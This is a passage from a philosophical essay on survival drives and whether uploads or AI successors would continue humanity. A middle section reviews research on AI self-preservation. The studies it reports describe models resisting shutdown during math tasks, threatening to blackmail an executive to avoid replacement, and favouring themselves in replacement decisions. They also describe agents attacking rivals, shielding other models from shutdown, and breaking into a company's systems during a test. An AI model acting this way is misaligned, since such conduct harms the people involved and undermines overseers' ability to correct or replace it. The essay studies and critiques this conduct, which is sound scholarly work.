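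The argument also requires that the machine's goal depend on what happens in the world after shutdown, and that the machine be able to work out that shutdown would interfere. Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the argument mathematical support in 2021 by showing that, in a class of idealized decision problems, the best strategies for most goals keep many options open. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne take the risk seriously but say that researchers are still investigating exactly how strong the argument is. They cite work by Gallow suggesting that some traditional versions may fail in standard decision theory if we know nothing about the machine's goals. They think the case is stronger if we assume that people will keep destroying AIs, replacing them with better ones and frustrating their goals. Developers already replace old models with better ones, though a model that cared only about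 its task would have no reason to object to a better successor.

In an essay in Human Progress, Boudry rejects the argument, pointing out that no chess engine resists being unplugged just before it delivers checkmate, even though it can't win a game when it is off. Its goal applies only within the game, whereas an animal's drives operate in every situation. He thinks designers should always give AI goals limited in this way, which the system pursues only while it is running and subject to further instructions.

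The chess engine is a poor guide to later systems because it represents only the board, not the plug. An AI that reads email and runs programs on a company's computers may have information about its own shutdown and the means to interfere. Boudry argues more convincingly that a goal can include permission to stop. "Fetch the coffee unless someone tells you not to" gives a robot much less reason to guard its off switch than "make sure there is coffee". This could solve much of the problem when developers specify a machine's goals directly. If they train the machine instead, they can reward it for complying with shutdown, but they can't be sure it has learned exactly the rule they intended.

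### Breeding and going feral

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection is already at work on AI because AI meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for it: models vary, later models inherit features from earlier ones, and only some survive in the market. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, so Hendrycks concludes that companies under pressure to compete will end up with deceptive and power-seeking AI.

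Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, summarizes the reply that he and the philosopher Simon Friederich published. They accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but so do dogs, and most dogs are friendly because breeders didn't let the aggressive ones reproduce. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. People decide which AI models to develop, and they mostly want helpful ones. A version of GPT doesn't produce the next one by defeating its rivals in the wild. Similarly, fierce competition between airlines has produced safer aircraft, because passengers avoid airlines that crash.

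This is a good answer to Hendrycks, since competition between companies doesn't have to make their products selfish. But it assumes that the people selecting can recognize what they don't want. Passengers notice a crash, whereas a bad disposition in an AI might stay hidden until the AI can act on it. Customers could also select for self-preservation by accident. If people grew fond of chatbots that seemed sad to be retired, and protested when a company retired them, the company might sell more chatbots like them.

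Domestication has also left the survival drive largely intact. Boudry himself observes that cattle still kick and bleat in distress after thousands of years of breeding. An AI has no wild ancestor whose instincts breeders must remove, so it ought to be easier to build one without a survival drive. But pretraining teaches it a wide range of human behavior, including how people plead, threaten and bargain for their lives.

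Boudry and Friederich's conclusion holds only while people control AI reproduction. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They warn that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may emerge soon. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry replies that this is much the same distinction he and Friederich drew. The two sides agree on more than the exchange suggests, since Boudry supports banning the release of self-replicating AI. He reasons that after programs had copied themselves for millions of generations outside human control, those that remained would tend to be hard to switch off. They would then have acquired something like a survival drive the way animals did.

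### What language models have done in tests

Since 2025, researchers have run many tests of whether language models behave as if they wanted to keep running. Typically, the model acts as an agent that can do things such as send email or run programs, and it receives information that somebody is about to shut it down or replace it.

In a test by the research group Palisade, models worked through a series of math problems until a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. Some interfered with the shutdown. To find out why, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) built a similar test at Google DeepMind, described in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, and ran it 1,000 times with each set of instructions. They counted a model as compliant only if it immediately asked for the next problem, so even trying to submit answers early was a failure.

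| What the instructions told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and it should comply | 84% |
| Complying with shutdown matters more than the math | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |

Gemini also complied every time the shutdown came after it had finished the problems. Unclear instructions therefore explain this behavior well. In 89% of the failures that followed an advance warning, the model considered in its written reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. In the discussion below the post, one researcher compares this to being told in an escape room that picking up the key will end the game early.

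A critic in the same discussion replies that this is instrumental self-preservation, since the model resisted when shutdown would have prevented it from finishing a task. On this view, clear instructions cover only one case, and nobody can write an instruction for every case. Both interpretations fit the results. The experiment suggests that a model can resist shutdown to finish some math problems. It gives no sign of a survival drive, which would probably not disappear when someone clarified the priorities.

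The results of a test by Anthropic, which makes Claude, are harder to explain. The test placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, where they handled email. In the best-known scenario, the model found evidence that an executive who planned to replace it was having an affair, and many models threatened to expose him. A passage from Anthropic's report, quoted in the discussion below Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, says most models still made the threat when they had no explicit goal and the replacement would have the same priorities and perform better. An agent that cared only about its work should have welcomed that replacement, unless it distrusted the description. Some models did express distrust, but others wrote that self-preservation was critical without connecting it to any task.

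Boudry regards this as storytelling. The emails hinted heavily at blackmail, and colleagues mourned the AI's shutdown as if a friend were about to be executed, so a model that had learned to continue stories continued this one. Anthropic later reached a related conclusion, that its safety training had gaps and Claude fell back on patterns from pretraining. According to The Next Web (2026), the company then trained Claude on new material, and every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on the test. This is good evidence that training can remove the behavior, at least in situations like those in the test. The article also notes that knowing the AI was only playing a part would not make the blackmailed executive any better off.

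Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 23 models the test scores of an AI system in use and of a slightly better candidate to replace it, and asked whether to switch. Each model answered once as the system in use and once as the candidate. A model that kept the old system in the first role but replaced it in the second had judged the same scores by different standards. Across 1,000 scenarios, the rate of such reversals ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok, and exceeded 40% for 13 models. Reversals were most common when the candidate was only slightly better. Models cited the drawbacks of switching when in the first role but dismissed them in the second.

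A reversal might show loyalty to a role rather than a wish to continue, just as lawyers argue for whichever client they have. A comparison with the same models' judgments as neutral advisers showed that the models with the highest rates went wrong mainly when acting as the system in use. The two roles therefore affected them unequally, but the comparison doesn't show why. Telling one Qwen model to accept replacement cut its rate from 76.6% to 32.1%, and describing the candidate as a fine-tuned version of the old system cut it to 67.9%. A low rate isn't always a sign of good judgment, since in a later test with real models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to be replaced by systems with worse scores than its own.

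Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, let models control creatures that needed energy to live. When two creatures were running out of energy with no food in sight, a creature controlled by GPT-4o attacked the other in 83.3% of trials. The figure fell to 16.7% after the researchers added one sentence telling GPT-4o that it was a player in a simulation game. Five of the eight models never attacked, and one of those, Claude 3.5 Haiku, usually shared its energy. The percentages are consistent with only six trials per model.

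Masumori and Ikegami interpret the fall as a sign of genuine survival instinct, because GPT-4o became less aggressive when told that this was a game. But a model imitating a character would also change its behavior if a sentence changed the story, and the instructions invited imitation by asking for the creature's "thoughts and feelings". In a second experiment, GPT-4o always went to collect a treasure when the way was safe, but in only a third of trials when a deadly poison zone lay in between. The models that entered the poison made about half as much progress as on the safe route, so they probably died before reaching the treasure. Turning back may have been no more instinctive than the coffee robot waiting for the truck to pass. Masumori and Ikegami's broader suggestion that models absorb survival habits from human writing is more convincing.

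Imitation could also explain why models sometimes acted to protect *other* models from shutdown, as researchers at the University of California found (Fortune, 2026). Instrumental self-preservation doesn't obviously predict this, and kin selection can't explain it, because the models have no history of relatives helping one another to reproduce. But people often protect friends and strangers, and models could have learned to imitate this from what people write about it.

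Uuk and colleagues call the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that it points towards self-preservation but has serious flaws. They don't mean that the risk is small. They assessed two studies, including Anthropic's, and found that role play and instruction-following could still explain the results. Neither study tested for slower strategies, such as gathering resources over months. The review covers only models released by mid-2025.

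Newer agents have done more serious damage, but a survival motive isn't needed to explain it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. A reader's comment on Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, calls this functional self-preservation. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

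So far, unclear instructions explain the math test, and imitation of human writing is the most likely explanation for most of the other cases. To show convincingly that a model has a survival drive, it would have to protect itself however people worded the instructions, even when there was no dramatic story to continue and a better successor was ready to do its job.

### The two kinds of motive compared

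Boudry thinks it is an unfortunate accident that English uses "goal" for both the drives of evolved creatures and the targets of machines. In his view, the drives are non-negotiable, apply everywhere and belong to a creature with a sense of self, while the targets are narrow and depend on context. Some of these differences are a matter of degree.

| | Evolved survival drive | Designed goal | Difference |
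|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Selection among organisms, with nobody choosing the result | A maker's rule, or training that a maker set up | Degree |
| Content | Needs of the body and the safety of others, especially relatives | Anything a maker can specify or reward | Degree |
| Link to feeling | Hunger, pain and fear enforce it | No known link | Kind, if the machine feels nothing |
| Removal by the holder | Can resist it, but can rarely get rid of it | Usually can't, though its makers often can | Degree |

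The origins of evolved drives and designed goals differ in degree, because training, like evolution, keeps what works and may produce aims that nobody chose. Domestication lies somewhere between the two. The drives and goals also overlap in content. Developers have trained models to argue for their own survival, and an agent told to run a business for a year has a much broader goal than a chess engine.

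Feeling is the best candidate for a difference in kind between evolved drives and designed goals. If a machine has no experiences, it has nothing like the misery of thirst, even if it does everything a thirsty animal would do. But nobody has a reliable test for machine consciousness, so this difference may not exist.

Another difference in kind, which doesn't depend on consciousness, is that an instrumental reason to survive disappears along with the goal that supports it, while a survival drive keeps operating even when its holder can see no reason for it. If someone cancels the coffee order, the robot has no remaining reason to avoid trucks. But a woman on a glass floor above a canyon may be certain that it will hold, and her heart will pound with fear anyway. A designed goal would persist in the same way if its content were survival itself.

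Shedding a motive can be harder for a machine than people sometimes assume. Developers can retrain a model, as Anthropic did with Claude, but the model can't usually retrain itself. A machine with the goal of fetching coffee may even have an instrumental reason to keep that goal, because without it the machine would stop fetching coffee. People have some power over their drives. Hunger strikers refuse food for weeks, and drugs can suppress appetite, though it usually returns when people stop taking them.

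### Which motives a merged being starts with

In case A, the woman keeps all her evolved drives. Her AI assistant is a tool, and its designed goals are not hers. Those goals could still influence her, and the results on replacement suggest she shouldn't rely on the assistant's opinion about whether to upgrade it.

The patient in case B also keeps her drives, provided that the artificial cells respond to hormones as well as nerve signals. Hunger depends partly on chemicals that the gut and fat tissue release into the blood, so a cell that handled only electrical signals would be a poor substitute. At month 100 she still looks for food when her stomach is empty, but whether she feels hungry depends on whether an artificial brain can be conscious.

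An upload in case C starts with the brain's part of each drive but no body to supply the rest. Engineers would have to simulate a stomach and a bloodstream, send constant signals that all is well, or send no signals. They would therefore be designing part of the upload's motives even if they had copied the brain perfectly. Its love for its children and its dread of death would probably carry over better than hunger, though dread may feel different without a racing heart. If two copies ran, both would start with the same fears, but each would fear for itself.

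In case D, the pair starts with both kinds of motive. The woman has hunger, fear and her attachments, and the AI has whatever its makers trained into it, including any aims they didn't intend. At first the AI may have a strong instrumental reason to keep her brain healthy, because the pair can do little without it. That reason weakens as the AI takes over more of the work, but her fear of dying doesn't depend on how useful her brain still is.

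## Judging a successor whose motives have changed

Engineers who simulate a body for an upload could leave out the dread of death. The upload would still have the original woman's memories, jokes and love for her children, but it wouldn't mind if someone offered to switch it off painlessly. Some philosophers hold that nothing could matter to a being with no life to maintain, so it could not be a continuation of us. Others would say it had only lost a bias that evolution gave us.

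Fearing death, wanting to live and having to act to stay alive are easy to confuse, but each can occur without the others. An oak has to keep itself alive but presumably feels no fear. An old man may want to live another summer without being afraid to die. A program may be trained to want to keep running while people power and repair its computer.

### The argument from staying alive

The philosopher Hans Jonas held that living things have a stake in the world because they have to work to exist. Unlike a stone, an organism has to keep exchanging matter with its surroundings or it dies. In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) build on Jonas and call a living being's "Yes!" to its own continued existence the "mother-value of all values".

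The enactive tradition explains minds by what living bodies do. Working in this tradition, Thompson (2004) describes in *Life and mind* how value could arise in a single cell. The cell produces its own boundary and the chemistry that maintains it, which makes it an individual distinct from its surroundings. Some things in those surroundings then help it to continue and others harm it. Bacteria swim towards sugar, for example. Sugar would be the same molecule without bacteria, but it is food only for an organism that can metabolise it.

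Applied to successors, the argument runs:

1. Things matter to a being only if they can go well or badly from its own point of view.
2. They can do so only if the being has to keep itself in existence.
3. A successor continues us only if things matter to it.
4. So a successor that doesn't have to keep itself in existence doesn't continue us.

Premise 2 is the hardest to defend. Jonas bases it largely on our own experience of wanting to live, which he thinks lets us recognize the same striving in other organisms. Villalobos and Ward, in *Lived Experience and Cognitive Science Reappraising Enactivism’s Jonasian Turn*, object that this is anthropomorphism. And even if value began with the need to survive, it may no longer depend on that need. Writing, for example, began largely as a way to keep accounts, but people now also use it for poetry. A woman can care whether her grandchildren will be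 happy after her death, though their happiness then can't help her survive.

Thompson also thinks that a cell can respond to what is good or bad for it without being conscious. Sugar may therefore matter to a bacterium that feels nothing. If mattering doesn't require feeling, a successor to which nothing matters in this sense might still have feelings and plans.

Jonas's argument doesn't count against a successor merely for being indifferent to death. A woman who lost her fear of dying would still breathe, digest and heal, so he would have no reason to exclude her. But he would have to exclude an upload that dreaded deletion if technicians did all the work of keeping it running. Froese adds in *Life is precious because it is precarious* that a living individual's existence is unique and irreplaceable, which is hard to say of an upload with backups.

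A machine that found its own energy and rebuilt its own parts might meet Jonas's requirement. Self-repair alone would probably not be enough. Thompson (2011) describes vesicles that make and repair their own membranes but can't adapt to their surroundings as bacteria do, because they have no metabolism.

### The argument from bodily regulation

Some neuroscientists reach a similar conclusion from how feelings work. Antonio Damasio describes feelings as "bearing witness to life within our minds", a phrase Thompson quotes. The brain monitors things like temperature and blood sugar, and feelings are how a person experiences whether the body is doing well. Anil Seth, in *Being You* (2021), argues that the brain constantly predicts the body's internal state to control it, and that emotions and the basic sense of being a self come from these predictions.

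If feeling depends on regulating a body that can come to harm, a successor without such a body feels nothing, even if it asks to live. There is strong evidence that many human feelings help regulate the body, as hunger, thirst and breathlessness obviously do, but this doesn't show that feelings can't arise in any other way. People with severe injuries high in the spinal cord lose sensation from most of the body and still report strong emotions. Their case doesn't refute the claim that feeling depends on regulating a body, because their brains still receive information about the body through the blood and through nerves that bypass the spinal cord.

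In 2019, Kingson Man and Damasio proposed building robots from soft, easily damaged materials. Such robots would have to keep themselves within safe limits, and might develop something like feeling without having evolved. Their concern for themselves would come from their designers. Seth is more doubtful about software and suspects that consciousness may require life. An upload's simulated stomach is a difficult case for both theories, because an empty one harms the upload only if the engineers decide it should.

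### The wish to exist as a bias

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, the philosopher of mind Metzinger (2017) calls the urge to go on existing our deepest cognitive bias. He thinks evolution made survival our default goal, so we will do almost anything to prolong our lives, even when it is irrational.

Metzinger imagines a superintelligent AI that shares our values and understands our minds better than we do. It discovers that conscious creatures suffer far more than they realize, that we care more about relieving suffering than about adding happiness, and that nobody can suffer from not existing. It concludes that it would be best if no more self-conscious beings came into existence. Metzinger expects that people would go to war with the AI however good its arguments were, whereas a fully rational AI would readily end its own existence if it saw good reasons to. He is not predicting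 any of this, and he admits that the claim about suffering might be false.

Metzinger is asking what would be good for us and not what would still be us. To get from his claim to a verdict on successors, one could argue as follows:

1. We want to go on living because evolution gave us the urge, not because we have judged our lives to be good.
2. The urge can make us cling to life against our own interests, so it is a bias.
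3. People who lose a bias are still the same people.
4. So a successor without the urge can still continue us.

An evolved motive is not a bias just because it evolved, since evolution also gave us love for our children. Metzinger needs a standard by which the wish to live is mistaken. He denies that there are moral facts, so the standard has to come from people's own values, and most people value being alive. In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor sees merit in the idea of existence bias but objects that Metzinger considers only how experiences feel, not people's life goals. Gloor also points out that the AI's verdict would depend on how it learned our values. If it inferred them from what people choose, it could never conclude that the wish to live was a bias. It could instead work out what people would want if they were better informed and more consistent, but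 there are many ways it could resolve their inconsistencies.

Premise 3 is true of small biases. A man who stops being afraid of spiders is still the same man. But Metzinger places existence bias "at the very bottom of the human self-model" and wonders whether our sense of self depends on predicting that we will continue to exist. If it does, removing the bias might remove the self.

People who already have little fear of death provide better evidence. The philosopher Rachell Powell says in Boston University's *The Big Picture* that she isn't afraid of disappearing, or of humanity disappearing, and nobody would infer that she isn't human. Soldiers and hunger strikers override their survival drive. But a hunger striker still feels hungry, and someone at peace with dying still pulls her hand away from a hot stove. These examples show that someone can be human without fearing death, but they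 don't show what would be left of a person who lost the whole survival drive.

### Four successors with the same body

A thought experiment about four women in the distant future can separate what a successor wants from where the want came from. All four descend from people alive today, have living bodies, and are equally clever and kind. Maya wants to live because she inherited the wish from her parents, as we did. Nell wants to live just as much, but her ancestors had lost the wish, and engineers restored it by editing her genes. Petra inherited a mutation that left her indifferent to whether she lives. Vera is equally indifferent because engineers edited out the wish before she was born. Petra and Vera eat when they are hungry and avoid pain, but have no preference between living and dying painlessly.

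| Successor | Jonas and Thompson | Damasio, Man and Seth | Metzinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya: inherited wish | Things matter to her | She can have feelings | She has our bias |
| Nell: installed wish | Things matter to her | She can have feelings | Engineers gave her our bias |
| Petra: inherited indifference | Things matter to her | She can have feelings | She lacks the bias by luck |
| Vera: installed indifference | Things matter to her | She can have feelings | She lacks the bias by design |

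All four women pass under the theories of Jonas and the neuroscientists, because they have living bodies. If the same minds ran on computers that other people maintained, Jonas would have to exclude all four, including the two who dreaded being switched off. Metzinger's claim gives no reason to exclude any of them in either form, though he would probably think Nell's engineers had repeated evolution's mistake.

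Nell might still worry that her wish to live isn't really her own. Weber and Varela contrast organisms, whose purpose is to keep themselves in existence, with artifacts, which always serve an outside purpose. If a company that sold medical care had installed her wish to live, it would profit from her fear. But a farmer's son may love farming for its own sake even if his parents had him because they needed help on the farm. Likewise, the engineers' reasons for giving Nell the wish are not part of what she wishes for.

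A person remembers an event only if the memory comes from experiencing it, but a wish is still a wish whatever caused it. A taste for olives that began with a head injury, for example, is still a taste for olives. The cause matters more to whether a particular person survives. If a clinic deletes a woman's wish to live and later restores it from a recording, the restored wish is linked to her earlier self. A new wish that happened to match would lack that link, though she may have thousands of other links to that self.

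In practice, the origin of a motive is useful evidence of its content. An inherited wish to live comes with hunger, fear and attachment to other people. An installed one might look the same in every test and turn out to be narrower, as with the AI that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin. Nell's engineers should therefore check their work more carefully than Maya's parents need to. But if the two wishes really are the same, their origins give no good reason to say that Maya continues us and Nell doesn't.

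### Which changes make someone seem a different person

A successor may lose one motive and keep everything else, so it matters how much each part of a mind counts toward personal identity. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) used five online experiments to study what ordinary people think about this.

In the first, 148 Americans read about Jim, who receives new brain tissue after a car accident. They rated whether he was still Jim from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 if nothing else about him changed, 2.7 if he could no longer recognize objects, and 3.7 if he lost either his memories or all his desires. Losing his moral conscience clearly had the largest effect, with an average of 4.8, but 4 was the neutral midpoint, so even then people leaned only slightly towards saying he was no longer Jim.

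In the second experiment, 209 people judged pills that would each remove a single trait. On average, they thought losing a moral trait would change someone by 61%, compared with 52% for personality, 40% for desires and 39% for memories. Among the memories, forgetting how to ride a bike scored 20%, while losing cherished memories of time with one's parents scored 53%. Moral traits also ranked highest when people imagined a soul moving to a new body, a person being reincarnated, or an old friend they had not seen for 40 years.

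None of the traits in the published tables is fear of death or the wish to live. The table below lists the closest ones.

| Trait | Result | Comparison in the same experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Having any desires at all | Losing them scored 3.7 out of 7 | Losing one's conscience scored 4.8 |
| Ability to feel pain | Losing it changes a person by 58% | 61% for the average moral trait |
| Cowardice | Losing it changes a person by 54% | 61% for the average moral trait |
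| Hunger | 3.2 out of 7 for moving with the soul | 4.7 for the average moral trait |
| Caution | Chosen in 28% of trials as likely to survive reincarnation | Bravery was chosen in 69% |

These results don't give a clear answer. People judged pain nearly as important as moral traits, perhaps because a being that can feel pain has moral claims on others. They rated bravery far above caution, though both concern how someone responds to danger. So a successor's attitude to danger may affect whether people see it as the same person mainly when they consider that attitude a virtue or a vice.

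Strohminger and Nichols (2015) then studied real changes. They surveyed 248 people who each knew a patient, mostly as a spouse or partner. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behavior, 114 had Alzheimer's disease, and 58 had ALS, which mainly affects movement. Respondents rated how far the patient was still the same person underneath, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 4.2 for ALS, although the three diseases had impaired daily life to a similar degree.

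The symptoms of these diseases overlap, so Strohminger and Nichols used a statistical model to estimate the separate effect of each change. With the other changes held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in moral change was associated with an increase of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived identity change. The figure for language problems was 0.15, and memory loss, depression and other personality changes had no measurable effect. Among the Alzheimer's patients alone, the estimate for memory loss was larger, at 0.28, but not statistically significant.

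The dementia study came slightly closer to testing survival drives. Among patients with frontotemporal dementia, lower motivation, changed eating habits and a stronger sex drive had no significant effect on perceived identity. But the study included only 76 of these patients, and its model included apathy in the moral factor because apathy tended to occur with antisocial behavior and a loss of empathy. The study therefore can't show whether a patient who had stopped caring about everything, including staying alive, would seem to be someone else.

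Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argue that such experiments measure similarity, not numerical identity, since a man who loses his conscience may seem like a different person but is still the same individual. Lithuanian has separate phrases for the two kinds of sameness, and researchers who used them found that people were more willing to say that someone who had lost his memory was numerically the same person.

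Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020), in *The moral self and moral duties*, tried to answer this criticism by also asking about duties. Their 290 participants imagined that a mad scientist had swapped the brains of a stranger and someone they loved. When both patients had lost their consciences, 40% said that neither was their loved one, compared with 18% when neither patient had changed psychologically. Participants also chose which patient to save. Everett and colleagues conclude that people track something like personal identity, since a loss of similarity alone shouldn't change what they owe to someone. But a woman may feel that she owes less to a husband who has become cruel without doubting that he is her husband. Even when the patients had lost their consciences, most participants didn't answer "neither".

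If ordinary judgments are a fair guide, an upload that kept its kindness and lost its dread of death would seem more like the original than one that kept the dread and became ruthless. But removing the dread might also damage the kindness. S.M., the woman who lost both amygdalae, has trouble recognizing fear in others' faces, and a successor that never feared anything might struggle to take other people's fears seriously. Other human traits may depend on evolved drives too. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggests that art and music may come mostly from drives to signal to other people, and that a successor with different drives might have neither.

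### Rewriting one's own motives

A successor that can edit its own mind may not keep the motives it starts with. Powell asks whether a machine's motives would persist once it could change its own code. The same question arises for uploads and for the AI in case D.

Suppose an upload rates its wish to live at 100 points and rejects any edit that would change the rating by more than one point. It may approve each edit for a good reason, such as worrying less during a system update. If every edit lowers the rating by a point, the wish will be gone after 100 edits, though the upload would have rejected a single edit that removed it.

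Its motives can drift even if the edits have no consistent direction. If each edit is equally likely to raise or lower the rating by a point, and the scale has no limits, the typical distance from the starting point after *n* edits is

√n

Drifting 100 points would therefore take about 10,000 edits. An upload that edited itself once an hour would make that many in under 14 months. People's values drift too, but people live for decades rather than millennia, and their bodies keep making them feel hunger and fear.

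Each edit also changes the mind that will judge the next one. Alexander illustrated this in *Schelling Fences on Slippery Slopes* (2012), in which Gandhi can earn a million dollars by taking a pill that makes him very slightly more willing to kill. He might accept because he could do a lot of good with the money, but he would then be a little less opposed to killing when he considered a second pill. Alexander's remedy is to choose a stopping point in advance and set a penalty for going past it.

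An upload could do something similar by comparing every proposed edit with a record of its original motives instead of its current ones. But this would also preserve its original mistakes. Gloor describes the same tension in moral inquiry, where we want to discover our blind spots but don't want "progress" that has nothing to do with our present goals. The upload would have to decide early whether its wish to live was open to revision.

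The psychological criterion does not reveal this kind of drift, because psychological continuity holds throughout, as it does with repeated upgrades. The upload could ask an old copy of itself to approve the edits, but running the copy would create a second candidate for being the original person.

### Whether an indifferent lineage would last

A lineage that doesn't care about its survival may not survive for long. Suppose it faces a 1% chance each year of a fatal accident that a little care would prevent. Its chance of lasting 500 years is less than 1%. A lineage that took enough care to reduce the annual risk to 0.01% would have a 95% chance. The first lineage might continue us perfectly well while it existed, but it would disappoint anyone who hoped merging would protect humanity from extinction.

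Successors indifferent to their own death wouldn't have to be careless with their lives. Petra doesn't mind dying, but if she loves her children, she has a reason to stay alive and look after them. If such successors copied themselves freely, selection might also give them a survival drive again, as Boudry fears it would with self-replicating AI.

Successors with a strong wish to live would carry a different risk, because they might compete with the remaining humans for land and electricity. If they were also more capable, they would probably win. But the drive alone doesn't make a being dangerous. Billions of people have it and very few of them kill, because they also have consciences, affections and laws. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that he could most easily accept AI successors that had no wish to take our place by force. Whether a successor meets that condition depends less on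 how much it wants to live than on what it would be willing to do to others to survive.

### Verdicts on the five cases

| Case | Has to keep itself alive | Moral character | Can rewrite its own motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: implant and assistant | Yes | Kept | Only as people do now |
| B: part-by-part replacement | Yes, though her brain cells are artificial | Kept | Perhaps, if she can reprogram the cells |
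| C: scan and copy | No, if other people maintain the computer | Kept at first | Yes, if it has access to its own program |
| D: while the brain lives | Yes | Kept as long as she influences the decisions | The AI part, if it has access |
| D: after the brain dies | No, if other people maintain the computer | Kept only as far as the AI took on hers | Yes, if it has access |
| E: AI built from scratch | No, if other people maintain the computer | No earlier character to keep | Usually only its makers can |

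The two copies in case C would both begin with the original's character, but they could then edit themselves differently. One might remove its dread of death and the other its pity, and people who had known the original would probably recognize the first more easily.

In case C, what Jonas cares about is lost when the scan destroys the living body, so later removing the upload's dread of death would make no difference to him. Someone who cares most about moral character would accept the scan if the upload were still kind, but would have to keep watching how it changed itself afterwards. An upload that wanted to reassure her could give up the power to edit its conscience while keeping the power to edit its fears.

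## Deciding whether replacement would be a loss

A successor could fail every biological test and still be kinder and happier than we are. Some philosophers think that the end of the human lineage would then be an improvement, and that we ought to bring it about on purpose. *Homo sapiens* could also survive while everybody's life is wretched, as in Finneron-Burns's Hell on Earth.

### Shiller's argument for making way

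Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, gives a careful version of the case for replacement. It can be set out in six steps:

1. We will be able to build artificial minds that match ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness.
2. We can build them without our vices and ailments, so their lives could be much better than ours.
3. Resources are limited, and the land, energy and effort that now support human lives could support better artificial ones.
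4. If we can make life much better for those who come after us without giving up much, we should, even if this changes who will exist.
5. We could let our species die out at a low cost to ourselves.
6. So once such beings are possible, we should let our species die out and leave them our resources.

Shiller does not propose killing anyone or stopping anyone from having children. Each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last people would have their artificial progeny for company. He leaves open whether we have a duty to do this and says only that it would be the good and decent thing to do.

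Shiller takes the first premise for granted, but a mistake about it would be disastrous. Suppose artificial lives would be ten times as good as ours if the machines were conscious, and worth nothing if they were not. Replacement would then have the higher expected value if the chance of consciousness were above 10%. But extinction is permanent, and waiting a century to find out whether the machines were conscious would take only 0.01% of the time available to an artificial civilization that would last a million years. A century might not be enough, though, and Shiller calls it very reasonable to think that we could never know whether we had created artificial minds. If so, waiting until we knew would mean never letting them replace us.

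The second premise looks harder to satisfy than it did in 2017. Shiller reasons that evolution made us cruel and unstable because it selected for survival rather than well-being, so beings we design need not have these faults. But today's language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of cruelty, and their developers often discover unwanted traits only after training.

Shiller defends the fourth premise by comparing it with a widely accepted rule against making small gains for ourselves that do far greater harm to future generations. Heavy pollution breaks this rule. Yet a decision to pollute affects who has children with whom, so the people who later live with the pollution would not have existed without it. If their lives are worth living, the pollution has not made any of them worse off. The rule must therefore forbid choosing a worse-off population over a better-off one,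 and Shiller thinks this gives us an equal reason to choose the better-off population when we can. He adds that most large policies have some bad effects in the far future, so we could hardly do anything if good effects didn't count too.

This is a good argument for caring how well future generations live, but it has unwelcome results when used to decide who those generations should be. Suppose the people of one country are much happier than their neighbors for reasons that nobody can change. By the same reasoning, it would be good and decent for the neighbors to have no more children and leave their land to the happier nation. Hardly anyone would accept this, though nobody would be killed and the average life would improve. Shiller could answer that real gaps between nations are smaller and easier to close than the gap between humans and well-designed machines. But then the machines should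 also be replaced as soon as somebody designed much better ones.

He also appeals to Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. However, that principle is about parents choosing among their own possible children, and nobody expects a couple to stay childless so that a happier couple can have a third child.

It is also doubtful that we ourselves would lose little by being replaced. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that people rely on there being later generations more than they realize. If we learned that the human race had become infertile, he thought, many of us would lose interest in projects like cancer research, even though we would live out our lives as usual. Shiller can reply that artificial progeny would continue our projects. This might comfort a novelist,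 but perhaps not a cancer researcher, because artificial progeny would never get cancer.

### Improving people instead of replacing them

Shiller considers three objections to his own view. One is that imperfections give our lives depth. He replies that we would be remarkably lucky to have exactly the right amount of misery. We don't teach our children to be bad with money so that they will enjoy being solvent later. If some imperfections do improve a life, designers could include them.

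Another objection is that humans add to the diversity of the world. Shiller answers that artificial beings could vary far more than people do, and that small communities could preserve the human species if its existence has value. The second answer is a large concession, because a few thousand people might be enough to keep *Homo sapiens* going, so our extinction may be unnecessary even on his account.

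The objection to Shiller's proposal that matters most for merging is that we could improve human beings instead. Shiller thinks it would be easier to start from scratch, because our bodies were not built for repair, and that even perfected humans would need food, space and farmland. But an upload wouldn't need farmland either, so case C could save many of the same resources. On the looser psychological tests of identity, it would also give the better lives to people who already exist. Merging is therefore an alternative to Shiller's proposal, and people who accept his premises could choose it before they considered letting others replace them.

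### Dietrich and the AI successionists

Eric Dietrich reached a similar conclusion ten years before Shiller, but he focused more on how people behave than on how they feel. In *After the Humans Are Gone* (2007), he argued that evolution gave us tendencies toward terrible conduct, including racism and child abuse, that education can't remove. He said it also gave us the ability to see that we ought to treat others well. He proposed building machines with this moral insight but without the cruelty, and then leaving the planet to them.

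Dietrich underestimates what laws and upbringing can do. Homicide rates in Europe were many times higher in the Middle Ages than they are now, and genes cannot have changed fast enough to explain the difference. His proposal also relies on humans, whose morals he considers poor, to design morally better successors.

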